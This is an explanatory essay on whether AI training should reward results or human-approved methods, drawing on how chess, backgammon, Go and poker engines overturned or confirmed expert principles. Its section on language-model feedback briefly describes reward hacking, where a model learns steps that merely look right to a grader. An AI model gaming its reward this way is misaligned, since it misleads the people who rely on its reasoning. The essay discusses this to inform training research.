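# What superhuman game engines reveal about rewarding human-preferred methods

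## Rewarding a result and rewarding a method

A game engine is a computer program that plays a board game such as chess, Go or backgammon. The best engines are stronger than any human player, and they have changed what experts believe about their games. An expert principle is a rule that strong human players teach and follow, such as not moving the pawns in front of a castled king. Engines have shown that some of these principles were wrong, and several of the engines that did so had learned mainly from the results of their own games.

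People who train other kinds of AI face a similar choice between rewarding a system for reaching a good result and rewarding it for working in a way that people recognise as good. Some researchers take the history of game engines as a reason to reward only the result. How strongly that history supports their view depends on how engines learn and on what exactly trainers reward when they reward a method.

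### How an engine chooses a move

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, describes the classic engine as a pair of functions. The search function simulates the look-ahead that players do in their heads, and the evaluation function scores how good a position is. Alan Turing wrote about this design in 1952, and Deep Blue still used it when it beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

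A game engine can rarely search to the end of the game, so it tries out moves and replies to some depth, scores the positions where it stops, and works backwards, assuming each side picks what is best for itself. Programmers call this rule minimax. Suppose a chess engine is comparing a knight move with a rook move, and the opponent has two sensible replies to each. The replies to the knight move lead to positions worth +3 and −2 to the engine, and the replies to the rook move lead to positions worth +0.5 and +0.4. The engine plays the rook move because a competent opponent would answer the knight move with the reply worth −2.

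For decades people wrote the evaluation function themselves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced DeepMind's engine AlphaZero, describes how the chess engine Stockfish worked in 2016. Stockfish scored a position as a weighted sum of features, including material, mobility, pawn structure, king safety and having both bishops. This is a handwritten evaluation, meaning an evaluation function whose terms people chose from expert concepts. If the weight on king safety is too high, the engine will tend to reject good moves that weaken its king's cover, unless the search runs deep enough to reach the benefit.

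AlphaZero has no such list. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a policy, which is a probability for each possible move, and a value, which is the predicted result on a scale from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win. The value serves as the evaluation function. The policy guides the search, which simulates many lines of play and favours moves with a high probability, a high value and few visits so far. When choosing a move to play, the engine favours those the search visited most. The policy's guidance lets AlphaZero search far fewer positions, about 80,000 a second in chess compared with about 70 million for Stockfish.

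The network starts with random weights, so its early games are nonsense. It improves through self-play, meaning that it plays against itself and learns from the games. At the end of each game the rules determine the result, and the training procedure shifts the network's value for each position towards it. If the network gave a position +0.3 and the side to move went on to lose, which counts as −1, the prediction was off by 1.3, and training reduces the square of that error. Training also shifts the policy towards the moves that the search favoured. The network's guidance on individual moves therefore comes from its own search, with no human opinion involved. TD-Gammon, the backgammon program that Tesauro (1995) describes in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, had learned from its own games a quarter of a century earlier, and AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and Hassabis (2017) present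 in *AlphaGo Zero*, learned Go the same way.

An analyst can compare two moves without asking an expert by using rollouts, which estimate how good a position is by playing it to the end many times. In backgammon, Tesauro explains, the analyst sets up the position after each candidate move, has a program finish the game several thousand times with different dice rolls, and prefers the move with the better average result. The program need not be especially good. By 1995, experts trusted rollouts by intermediate programs for choosing moves in most ordinary positions, though they trusted them less for decisions about doubling the stakes.

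Elo is a rating scale for comparing whole players, whereas rollouts compare moves. The difference between two players' ratings predicts their expected score per game, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half. In the conversion table of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, a lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of 0.64, 200 points to 0.76, and 400 points to 0.92. An engine rated 3,400 should therefore score about 76 points in 100 games against one rated 3,200, perhaps from 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses. A widely used formula, 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) for a lead of D points, gives almost the same figures. Ratings are comparable only within one pool of players, so an engine's 3,400 on a list of engines is not on the same scale as a grandmaster's 2,700.

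### Feedback on answers and feedback on steps

A language model, the kind of system behind AI chatbots, first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Developers then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to a question, each answer is scored, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Models for hard problems write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can score the reasoning as well as the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports training a model on mathematics problems by checking its final answer against the known one, with a further reward for keeping to a set layout and none for the content of the reasoning. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) compares feedback on the final result with feedback on each step of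 the written reasoning. The step scores usually come from a separate model trained to give them, called a process reward model.

An outcome reward is a training signal that depends only on the final result, such as a won game or a correct answer. A process reward is a training signal for intermediate steps, whatever the standard for judging them. Process rewards are attractive because the final result doesn't show which steps deserve credit for it. Tesauro calls this the temporal credit assignment problem. It arises in backgammon, where a game between people lasts fifty or sixty moves, and in long chains of written reasoning. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), outcome rewards are simple but sparse, while process rewards give plenty of feedback but need expensive labels and are prone to reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did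 not intend.

An approval reward is a process reward whose standard is whether people, or a model trained on their judgements, like the step. OpenAI recommended process supervision partly because it encourages the model to follow a "human-approved process". The instruction in that work, though, was to reward correct steps, and checking a line of algebra involves more than taste. But once a step goes beyond what the grader can follow, the grader can report only that it looks right, and a model can learn to produce steps that look right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that if the reward goes to plausible steps rather than valid ones, the model may come to sound correct while growing less reliable.

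A process reward need not follow human taste at all. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, score a step by how much it changes the chance that the solution will end in the right answer:

reward for a step = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

In one example, one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and another, taken from a different partial solution, raises it by 0.20. The harmful step can still leave the model with the better chance if it started from a good enough partial solution, so scoring the chance of success after each step can rank the two differently from scoring the change each step makes. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) scores the chance after the step, defined as the probability that the final answer will be correct given the problem and all the steps so far. Researchers estimate such probabilities by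 having a model finish the solution many times from the same point and counting how often it gets the answer right, a method similar to the one backgammon analysts use.

Scores of this kind can favour steps that a teacher would cross out. Setlur and colleagues point out that a model may need to write something trivial, repetitive or even incorrect on its way to the answer. The method still needs a way to check whether the final answer is right.

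A hypothetical chess move shows how far the three rewards can diverge. White has castled on the king's side and pushes the pawn in front of the king two squares, against the expert principle of leaving such pawns alone. Suppose the training program scores 55 points per 100 games as White when it plays on from the original position with its usual mix of moves, and 62 when it plays on after the pawn push. In this game, though, White blunders a rook thirty moves later and loses.

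The outcome reward is −1 for every move White made, including the pawn push and the blunder. A process reward for progress gives the push 0.62 − 0.55 = +0.07. An approval reward might come from a panel of grandmasters who score moves from −1 to +1. They give the push −0.6 because they dislike holes around a king.

The outcome reward looks like the worst guide of the three in this one game, because it penalizes a good move for a mistake that came much later. Over thousands of games, that bad luck averages out. Games with the pawn push average 0.62 points, or +0.24 on the scale from −1 to +1, while games from the original position average +0.10, so training slowly shifts the program towards the push. More games would not correct the grandmasters' −0.6, because if they are wrong about the move, they are wrong about it every time. The example assumes they are wrong, but in a different position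 the push might lower White's score from 55 to 40 percent, and their low mark would then have saved the program many lost games.

### The argument from games to AI training

Silver and Sutton (2025) make a strong version of this argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. David Silver is the first author of the AlphaZero paper, and Richard Sutton developed the learning method that TD-Gammon used. They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert judges an AI system's actions without waiting for the consequences. Training on these judgements, they write, usually leads to "an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", because the system cannot discover strategies that the expert undervalues. They would instead use "grounded" rewards, which come from the environment, and they cite the new strategies that AlphaZero found in chess and Go as the kind of discovery that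 AI lost when it turned to human data. Investors have funded the idea, and Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports a $5 billion valuation for Silver's startup, which aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs.

Written out, the argument has four premises.

1. Expert judgements of method are sometimes wrong, in ways that a stronger player can find.
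2. Training towards those judgements holds a learner back.
3. Feedback on AI reasoning resembles such training in the relevant respect.
4. A better signal, the result, is available.

The conclusion is that developers should not reward capable AI for using methods that look familiar.

Premise 1 is a historical claim, which Tesauro made about backgammon and Othello in 1995. He said that experts had held many beliefs almost unanimously, and later became just as firmly convinced that those beliefs were mistaken. A change of opinion is not quite enough to support the premise, since fashions change among experts too. Supporting it also takes evidence other than opinion, such as rollouts or match results, that the old judgement was worse.

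One can accept all that and still reject premise 2. Pupils overtake teachers who were wrong about many things, and a learner might start from a flawed principle and later drop it. Premise 2 therefore needs a mechanism. One candidate is the ceiling that Silver and Sutton describe. If the reward is highest when the learner does what the expert would have done, the learner gains nothing by doing better. Another is that the learner stops trying unfamiliar things and so never finds the better method. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this second reason for skipping the usual training on worked examples before reinforcement learning, offering the hypothesis that "human-defined reasoning patterns may limit model exploration". There are also several ways to train towards expert judgement. A programmer can write it into an evaluation function, a network can imitate recorded expert games, or a rater can mark each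 move. Evidence that one of these holds a learner back is not automatically evidence against the others.

Premise 3 extends the argument from board games to language models. The "relevant respect" is presumably that both kinds of training reward the learner for agreeing with what the judge already believes, whether or not acting on that belief works. Silver and Sutton illustrate the worry with a system trained on human thoughts and expert answers from 5,000 years ago, which might have explained a physical problem by appealing to spirits in objects. The two kinds of training are closely alike if graders mark down steps for being strange, but much less so if graders mark down only steps that contain a mistake.

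In a game the rules settle who won, and a computer can play as many games as its owner will pay for, so premise 4 holds almost by definition. Something similar is true of mathematics with known answers and programming with good tests. For most other work, somebody has to decide what counts as the result and how to measure it. Silver and Sutton suggest exam results as a reward for a tutoring system, and heart rate and sleep as part of the reward for a health assistant. They also count human feedback as a grounded reward when it reports consequences, as when someone eats a cake and says whether it was good, but not when an expert marks the recipe beforehand. Premise 4 requires both that such signals exist and that they be better training targets than the expert's mark, so the measured result must be close to what people actually wanted.

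The conclusion applies only to approval rewards. A developer who accepts all four premises can still reward steps for progress, as with the +0.07 for the pawn push. The word "capable" limits the conclusion further, because Premise 1 is about errors that only a stronger player can find. A program that still loses its rook by accident has more basic things to learn from a grandmaster.

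## Expert principles that engines overturned, confirmed or restored

Premise 1 is that expert judgements of method are sometimes wrong. Experts can be wrong about a principle in different ways, and the difference matters when the principle is used to grade a learner. A principle may be false, as when textbooks call an ending drawn although one side can force a win. It may hold in most positions but have more exceptions than its teachers thought. Or it may describe a real advantage but give it the wrong weight, so that players give up too much to get it. A grader who enforces a false principle misleads the learner every time it comes up. A grader who overlooks some exceptions is still right most of the time, and one who has a weight slightly wrong does harm only where two moves are nearly equal.

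### How good the evidence is

The best evidence against a chess principle is proof, which exists for positions with few pieces. An endgame database lists every legal position with a given set of pieces and the result if both sides play perfectly. The program that builds it works backwards from checkmate. It marks a position as a win if the player to move can checkmate or reach a position already marked as a loss for the opponent, and as a loss if every move gives the opponent a won position. It repeats these steps until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. The method uses no evaluation function, so the results don't depend on anyone's judgement.

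Rollouts can evaluate any backgammon position, but their results can be wrong. The dice may favour one move by luck, but playing more games corrects for this. The program playing the games may also play some kinds of position badly, and it will repeat those mistakes however many games it plays.

Backgammon players value a move by the average number of points per game that follow from it. A win counts one point, or two if the loser has not taken any checkers off the board (a gammon), and a doubling cube lets the players raise the stakes. A move that is better by 0.01 therefore earns, on average, ten extra points in a thousand games.

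In Michael Depreli's comparisons of backgammon programs, a weaker program's rollouts were more accurate than a stronger program's ordinary search, even when judged by the stronger program's own rollouts. In 2010 Depreli had several programs judge the same 500 games, and volunteers used GNU Backgammon to roll out some 4,900 decisions on which the programs disagreed. Two years later another team repeated the rollouts with eXtreme Gammon 2, a stronger program. *Which Backgammon Program Is Strongest?* reports that, measured against the new rollouts, the choices of the old rollouts lost 6.3 points in total, while those eXtreme Gammon 2 made by ordinary search at its deepest setting lost 9.2.

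A rollout can still be badly wrong about a single position. *Wiggins's Boards, Blots, and Double Shots* re-examines a backgammon book that relied on rollouts by Jellyfish, the strongest program of its day. In one position, eXtreme Gammon's rollout scored a different move 0.124 points higher than the book's choice, a large margin in backgammon.

One engine's evaluation of a single move, without a rollout, is even weaker evidence. Tesauro reports that TD-Gammon's estimates were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more. It still chose good moves because the positions it compared were so similar that its errors were nearly equal and cancelled out. Match wins show that an engine is strong overall, but they add little evidence for any particular move, since a strong engine can win a game despite that move.

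### An ending that textbooks called drawn

For more than a century, chess players thought that a king and two bishops against a king and knight was a draw, and textbooks repeated this. Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz had published a defence in 1851 in which the knight stands diagonally next to a corner square, with its king close by, and the bishops appear unable to separate them.

Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, built a database for this ending in the early 1980s. It showed that the bishops win from nearly all ordinary positions, including the one that Kling and Horwitz had considered a draw. Winning the knight can take as many as 66 moves, and no human player had found the method.

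The win can take longer than the rules allow, because a player in chess can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. FIDE extended the limit to 75 moves for this ending and a few others in 1989, then went back to fifty for all of them in 1992. The old advice was wrong about what perfect play achieves, but it is less bad in practice, because under today's rules a defender who starts from one of the positions that are hardest to win can still draw.

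This case is enough to establish premise 1, which says only that experts are "sometimes" wrong. It doesn't show how often they are wrong or how much their errors hurt their results. Backgammon has the best figures on both.

### Joe Sylvester's 4-4

In backgammon, each player moves fifteen checkers towards home along a track of 24 points, which the player numbers from 24 down to 1 in the direction of travel. Two or more checkers on a point block the opponent from landing there. A single checker on a point is a blot, and an opponent who lands on it hits it and sends it back to the start.

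In the final match of the 1988 World Cup of Backgammon, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4, which gave him four moves of four spaces each. He used two to hit a blot and make his 4-point. He used the other two to bring a pair of checkers from his 11-point to his 7-point, where they blocked the opponent better. Three world-class commentators approved, and Tesauro finds it hard to imagine a good human player doing anything else.

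TD-Gammon chose the same first two moves, but used the others to advance a pair of checkers on the opponent's side of the board from the 21-point to the 17-point. Experts of the time would have objected because they thought the 21-point was a better anchor (a safe foothold in enemy territory) than the 17-point, and the 7-point a better block than the 11-point. But TD-Gammon's rollout put its own play ahead by nearly a tenth of a point per game. According to Tesauro, most experts accepted this result, and the 17-point began to look like a much better anchor in general than people had realised.

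If the rollout is right, the experts weighed the factors wrongly. The 7-point is a good block and the 21-point is a good anchor, but the difference between the two anchors was smaller than they believed, and other features of the position mattered more. However, the same program proposed the play and rolled it out, so a flaw in its evaluation would have affected both. A lead of a tenth of a point can also be reversed, as the swing of 0.124 in the Jellyfish position shows. The commentators were probably wrong, but the evidence is much weaker than Thompson's proof.

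### The rise, fall and partial return of the slot

The most famous case in backgammon concerns three opening rolls, 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1. A player normally uses the larger number to bring a checker down from the 13-point, then chooses how to play the 1. One option is to slot, moving a checker from the 6-point to the 5-point and leaving it there alone. The 5-point is the most valuable point to own early in the game, and if the opponent doesn't hit the checker, the player can usually cover it on the next turn. After an opening 2-1, 28 of the 36 possible rolls cover it. But 15 of the opponent's 36 rolls hit the checker, sending it back 20 spaces. The other option is to split, moving one of the two rearmost checkers from the 24-point to the 23-point for a small gain at little risk.

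In Tesauro's account, TD-Gammon clearly overturned expert opinion. He writes that nearly all experts chose the slot for thirty years. In 1992 Bill Robertie, a backgammon writer and former world champion, published an article on TD-Gammon that included a rollout favoring the split. A few top players tried the split and did well in tournaments, others followed, and by 1995 the slot had virtually disappeared from tournament play.

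The figure of thirty years is an exaggeration. Robertie (2006), in *Playing the Slot-or-Split Rolls*, writes that the split was the accepted play with 2-1 for at least a century and a half before the 1970s. A new generation of players, many of them from chess, then brought in the slot. They cared less about racing home and more about building rows of points to block the opponent. He recalls that by the end of the 1970s one could play a whole tournament without seeing anyone split with any of the three rolls.

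Older books bear him out. *How to Play the Opening Rolls* (Keith, 2006) quotes advice from the period on each roll, and the advice conflicts. Obolensky and James praised the split with 2-1 in 1969. In 1970 Jacoby and Crawford called the 4-1 slot wonderful when it works but worried about the two exposed blots, and they thought the split with 5-1 quite good. In 1974 Cooke and Bradshaw instead told readers to gamble for the 5-point with 5-1. Two years later Paul Magriel judged the slot with 5-1 neither necessarily better nor worse than the split, while Phillip Martyn warned against slotting with 4-1. A near-consensus existed by the end of the 1970s, but it was perhaps fifteen years old when TD-Gammon challenged it, at first favouring a return to nineteenth-century play.

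The slotters had reason to be confident. Robertie says the results seemed to settle which style was better, because advocates of the new style became the dominant stars and displaced the old racers. But those results were weak evidence about the slot itself. The new players may have won because they understood the middle game better, in which case they would have kept winning with either opening. A rollout avoids this confusion by having the same program play both sides after each opening move.

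It does so only if the program can play the resulting positions well, and some top players doubted that in the 1990s. When the opponent hits the slot, the player who slotted falls behind in the race and more often ends up in a back game, which means holding points deep in the opponent's home and waiting for a late chance to hit. Robertie says the early neural networks played back games horribly. A program that mishandles back games will lose too many of the games in which the opponent hits the slot, so the slot's average result will be too low. Playing more games would not have corrected this, just as it would not have corrected the grandmasters' low mark for the pawn push.

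The expert Kit Woolsey raised this possibility in March 1995, the month Tesauro's article appeared. A reader on an internet forum who had seen the article asked whether slotting was now considered inferior. In *Opening Rolls*, Woolsey (1995) replied that the two plays came out about equal with 2-1 in rollouts from three programs, while the split was clearly better with 4-1 and a bit better with 5-1. He warned that a program weak in back games might underrate the slot. Keith sampled about 2,500 openings for each roll, played on an internet server between 1994 and 2004, mostly by advanced players and experts. These players still slotted with 36 percent of their 2-1s, 20 percent of their 4-1s and 24 percent of their 5-1s. Tesauro was writing about tournaments, where fashion may have been stricter.

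The sceptics turned out to be partly right. Snowie 4, released in 2002, played back games much better than its predecessors. The review *Snowie 4* reports that the program favoured slotting with 2-1 in almost any situation, which rollouts by earlier programs had never done. In Keith's 2006 rollouts with GNU Backgammon, the slot with 2-1 scored +0.0088 and the split +0.0045. With both 4-1 and 5-1, the slot came out behind by 0.0087.

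The most detailed later figures come from volunteers using eXtreme Gammon. eXtreme Gammon's *Opening in unlimited game (no Jacoby)* covers ordinary play for points, in which gammons count double. Its *Opening at 1 away* covers the last game of a match when both players need one more point, so a gammon is worth no more than a plain win. The table gives the slot's lead over the split in points per thousand games, with a minus sign where the split is better.

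| Opening roll | 2006 rollouts | 2011–12 rollouts | 2011–13 rollouts, gammons worth nothing extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | +4.3 | +8.1 | +14.6 |
| 4-1 | −8.7 | −6.9 | +3.2 |
| 5-1 | −8.7 | −19.5 | +0.1 |

The 2006 rollouts leave out the doubling cube, which may explain part of the difference between the first two columns. Luck can't explain the slot's lead with 2-1 in the later rollouts, which ran to 46,656 games for each play. The result for 4-1 in ordinary play comes from only 2,592 games, and the program estimates a 20 percent chance that the slot is the better play.

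For ordinary play, the current advice is therefore to slot with 2-1 and split with 4-1 and 5-1. In *Rough and Ready Rules for Rookies*, Reichert (2021) calls this the "current hard facts". The quotation marks are his, and he had seen earlier hard facts change. In 2004 Walter Trice summarized the programs' lessons on openings as, for the most part, "never slot and always split", but by 2013 three of the fifteen opening moves had changed again.

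The old rule of slotting with all three rolls was too broad, and so was the rule that replaced it. With 2-1, the programs of the early 1990s led some players away from what now looks like the better move. The programs were right about the other two rolls, but the gain was at most about twenty points in a thousand games, and it disappears when gammons don't count. Slotting with 4-1 wins slightly more games than splitting but also loses more gammons, and Keith attributes splitting's entire advantage to those gammons.

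An expert who learns from an engine which play is better can still be wrong about why. To explain the rollouts, Robertie argued in 2006 that the case for slotting depends on where the checker brought down with the larger number lands. He reasoned that after 4-1 it lands on the 9-point, where so many rolls already make a good block that slotting isn't worth the risk, a point Woolsey had made in 1995. After 5-1 it lands on the 8-point, where it adds almost nothing, so Robertie considered the choice close. But in later rollouts the slot does worse with 5-1 than with 4-1, the reverse of what his account predicts.

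Keith reminds his readers that a rollout finds the move that does best when the program plays both sides. Against people, a different move may do better. Reichert recommends slotting with all three rolls to players at his level, because opponents often reply too timidly and their mistakes should more than make up for the small theoretical loss. On that view, the old principle was good advice for beating people even where it was wrong about perfect play.

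### Other backgammon openings

An opening 5-2 supports premise 1 better than the famous slot does. Before the 1990s experts agreed on playing the 2 by bringing a second checker down from the 13-point, and all sixteen experts Robertie surveyed in 1984 chose that play. Martyn told readers in his book never to play the alternative, advancing a rear checker from the 24-point to the 22-point, because a reply of 5-5 would be a disaster. But 5-5 comes up only once in 36 rolls. In Keith's rollouts, advancing the rear checker came out ahead by 0.0055 points, and he concluded that expert opinion had been "dead wrong" for decades. Unlike the verdict on 2-1, this one has held up with stronger programs. eXtreme Gammon's rollouts put the lead at 0.0143 points, with a 96 percent chance that advancing the rear checker is the better play.

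"Dead wrong" fairly describes how certain the experts were, but it overstates how much they lost. A loss of 0.0143 points per game is about fourteen points in a thousand games that open with 5-2. Only one game in fifteen opens with that roll, and a given player rolls it in half of those.

Many players of the 1970s made a larger mistake with 5-3. They used it to bring two checkers down from the 13-point and thought it premature to make the 3-point, which is too deep in the home board to block much. Making the 3-point is better by 0.079 points in eXtreme Gammon's figures, more than five times the error with 5-2. Martyn had already written in 1976 that people who thought the 3-point worthless early on were wrong, and most strong players came to agree during the 1980s, before neural networks could play well. On this evidence, people may be most likely to notice the largest errors unaided, and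 the opening errors left for engines to find were mostly small.

With 6-4, the engines added an option without removing the old ones. According to Woolsey, players once laughed at making the 2-point with this roll, but he already listed it as a serious contender in 1995. In eXtreme Gammon's later rollouts, it is within 0.0002 points of the best play. Players disliked the 2-point because it is too deep to block much. That is still true, but the move wins more gammons than its rivals. When gammons don't count, it falls clearly behind.

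### Move 37 and the early corner invasion

Opening positions in Go are far too complex for an exact database, so the evidence about them consists of engines' evaluations and victories. The best-known example is move 37 in the second game of the March 2016 match between DeepMind's AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones on the fourth line. Players had long learned to avoid this because it lets the opponent take solid territory along the fourth line, and the influence gained towards the centre seemed too small a return.

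Michael Redmond, an English-language commentator and professional of the highest rank, found the move very strange, and his fellow commentator Chris Garlock first took it for a mistake. Lee spent more than ten minutes on his reply. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, and DeepMind reported that it had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo won, and professionals came to admire the move.

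The commentators' reaction is good evidence about human habits. It shows that a move can look like an error to excellent judges and still belong to a winning game, and a grader judging the move on sight would have marked it down. The evidence that the move was better than the normal alternatives is weaker. It consists of one engine's evaluation and one win, which came 174 moves later and also depended on the moves in between. At most, Move 37 revealed an exception, and professionals did not conclude that stones generally belong on the fifth line.

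Engines changed professional play more through the early invasion at the 3-3 point. Many players open by placing a stone on the 4-4 point, which is on the fourth line from each edge of a corner. An opponent can invade underneath it at 3-3 and take the corner, but the defender gets an outward-facing wall of stones in exchange. Teachers used to warn against invading early because the wall would be useful all over an empty board, while the corner was worth only a few points.

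A later version of AlphaGo, playing as Master, won sixty online games against top professionals around the turn of 2017. In some of them it invaded at 3-3 within the first few moves. It also left out a second-line exchange that human players had treated as part of the sequence, which left the defender's wall less solid. Professionals soon took up the invasion. Independently developed engines such as Leela Zero and KataGo play it too, which is stronger evidence than one program's play, although these engines learn in a similar way to AlphaGo and could misjudge the same positions.

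This looks like another error of weight. Experts were right to compare corner territory with outward influence, but they overrated the influence. They also judged the invasion by a sequence that favored the defender more than necessary, so part of their mistake was in the follow-up rather than the principle. The error is harder to measure than in backgammon because nobody can play a Go opening out to a known result.

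### Donk betting in poker

Poker players can't see their opponents' cards, so the value of a bet depends on how often a player makes the same bet with other hands. *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (2019) describes Pluribus, a program built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm that learned six-player no-limit Texas hold'em by playing against copies of itself. Over 10,000 hands at tables with five professionals, Pluribus won an average of 4.8 big blinds per hundred hands, with a standard error of 2.5. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand.

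"Donk bet" is poker players' rude name for a bet by someone who ended the previous round by calling and now bets first instead of waiting for the raiser to act. The usual advice is to check, because the raiser tends to have the stronger hand and will often bet anyway, so betting first seems to give away information without gaining anything. Brown and Sandholm report that, contrary to this advice, Pluribus makes donk bets far more often than professionals do.

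Its winnings reflect its whole strategy and don't show how much the donk bets contributed. A backgammon-style rollout would not show this either. If a player donk-bets only with strong hands, opponents learn to fold, so the bet is profitable only as part of a suitable mixture. A professional who copied the habit without the rest of the strategy might lose money. The evidence suggests only that "never donk-bet" has more exceptions than players supposed.

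Pluribus also confirmed strong players' advice against limping, which means entering a hand by matching the big blind rather than raising. They make an exception for whoever has already posted the small blind. Pluribus tried limping early in its training and gradually gave it up, except in the small blind.

### What engines confirmed

Agreement of this sort gets less attention than Move 37, so a list of famous cases tends to overstate how often experts are wrong. It is also stronger evidence that the experts were right when the engine had no human games to copy, and AlphaGo Zero is the clearest example. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), the research paper on the program, reports that it found several of the standard corner sequences, called joseki, that human players had worked out over centuries. It later came to prefer some previously unknown variations. Human beginners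 learn early about ladders, long chases in which one side keeps threatening to capture a group of stones, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network. They recorded the network's internal activity on many positions, at many stages of training, and tested whether a simple linear formula could use that activity to predict measures such as the material balance or the king safety score from Stockfish's handwritten evaluation. This worked for many concepts, which became readable as the program learned, even though AlphaZero had never been given Stockfish's scores. The researchers also tested which human concepts best predicted AlphaZero's own evaluation of a position. Early in training it was mostly material, while mobility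 and king safety began to matter later.

A network's activity might contain information about king safety as a by-product of something else, so finding a concept there doesn't prove that the network uses it. Nor does a formula that recovers Stockfish's score for king safety show whether Stockfish gave that score the right weight in its total. The study therefore supports the view that human players had noticed real features of chess, but it provides less evidence about the particular rules they built on them.

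Chess beginners learn that a knight or a bishop is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) estimated the values by fitting a formula that predicts the results of AlphaZero's games against itself from the pieces on the board. With the pawn set at 1, they obtained 3.05 for the knight, 3.33 for the bishop, 5.63 for the rook and 9.5 for the queen. The order is the traditional one, except that the bishop is worth slightly more than the knight, as many masters had long suspected. The rook's value changed most in relative terms, rising by about an eighth.

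In backgammon's opening rolls, engines upheld the experts wherever a wrong choice would have lost a lot of points, with the old treatment of 5-3 as the nearest thing to an exception. In Keith's sample, 99.9 percent of players used an opening 3-1 to make the 5-point, and eXtreme Gammon's analysis puts that play 0.24 points ahead of the next best. Players were almost as unanimous about making the 4-point with 4-2, which leads by 0.17. They have long argued over whether to slot or split with 2-1, where the gap is 0.008, about a thirtieth of the gap with 3-1. Experts may be less reliable in the rest of the game, where positions are less familiar. With Sylvester's 4-4, three excellent judges missed a tenth of a point.

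## Learning from experts compared with learning from self-play in backgammon and Go

Most of the expert errors that engines found in backgammon openings lose only a hundredth or two of a point per game. A learner that copied them exactly would be barely weaker, so premise 2 needs separate evidence that training towards expert judgement holds a learner back. The ideal test would take two copies of one program, train one on expert play and the other on the results of its own games, and keep everything else the same. Backgammon and Go each have a pair of programs that comes close to this, though the programs in each pair differed in more than their source of training.

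### Neurogammon and its teacher

Gerald Tesauro built both backgammon programs. *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, by Tesauro and Sejnowski, describes the earlier one, which learned from an expert's scores. Tesauro, a strong player, acted as the expert and scored moves in 3,202 positions from −100 for the worst possible move to +100 for the best. A neural network then learned to predict his scores. He could not score every legal move, so the training procedure skipped most of the unscored ones and gave the rest random scores that tended to be negative, on the assumption that a move he had passed over was probably bad. The network won about 59 percent of its games against Gammontool, a Sun Microsystems program, but it made a terrible blunder in roughly every second game.

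Tesauro then trained the network on an expert's chosen moves instead of scores. He explains in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* that experts seldom think in absolute scores, and that it is much easier to record which move they pick. He played both sides of 400 games and recorded his moves. For each roll, the training procedure paired the position he chose with each position he could have reached instead, and adjusted the network to score his choice higher. This raised the network's win rate against Gammontool to 64 percent. The network also made fewer mistakes, and those it still made were easier to understand.

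Neurogammon came out of this work. Its input gave the number of checkers on each point and a few handmade features, quantities that Tesauro thought an expert would want to know about a position. Tesauro reported in *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad* (1989) that it won all five of its matches at the first Computer Olympiad in London and became the first learning program to win a tournament.

### How TD-Gammon learned from its own games

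A network trained on expert play is given a preferred move for each position, but in self-play the only outside information is the result at the end of the game. TD-Gammon gets a training signal for earlier positions by comparing its own successive predictions, a method called temporal difference (TD) learning. Suppose the network gives White a 0.50 chance of winning in one position and 0.60 in the next. The later estimate takes account of one more roll and one more move, so it is probably more accurate, and training raises the earlier estimate towards it.

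The full rule, TD(λ), also corrects the estimates for positions further back:

change in w = α × (Y(t+1) − Y(t)) × [∇Y(t) + λ∇Y(t−1) + λ²∇Y(t−2) + … + λ^(t−1)∇Y(1)]

Here w is the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, and Y(t) is its estimate at move t. The difference Y(t+1) − Y(t) is the error to correct. Each gradient ∇Y lists how much an estimate would change if each weight rose slightly, so shifting the weights along it raises the estimate. The constant α sets the step size, and λ, a number from 0 to 1, determines how quickly the correction fades for earlier positions.

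In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro set the learning rate α to 0.1 and the decay parameter λ to 0.7. Each error then adjusts the current position's estimate at full weight, the previous one at 0.7, the one before that at 0.49, and the one from ten moves back at less than 0.03. Training would move each estimate only toward the next one if λ were 0, and in effect toward the final result if λ were 1.

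When the game ends, the actual result replaces the next estimate in the formula, with 1 for a White win and 0 for a Black win. All earlier updates move one of the network's estimates towards the next. The network also chooses the moves for both sides, by scoring the position after each legal move and taking the best. Tesauro saw a danger that a network trained this way might settle on a strategy that works against itself but is poor against other opponents. He expected his simplest experiment, with a network that started with random weights and saw just the raw board, to be only a baseline.

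Tesauro writes that backgammon networks given only the raw board position and trained by self-play learned in their first few thousand games to hit the opponent's blots, avoid leaving their own exposed and build new points. They learned more sophisticated ideas after several tens of thousands of games. The best of these networks played 200,000 games against itself, which took two weeks on an IBM workstation.

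### What the backgammon comparison held fixed

Tesauro again tested his programs mainly against Gammontool. He estimated that beginners beat it about 40 percent of the time, decent intermediate players 60 percent and experts 75 percent. The table gives the win rates of four of his programs against it, arranged by what they learned from and what input they received.

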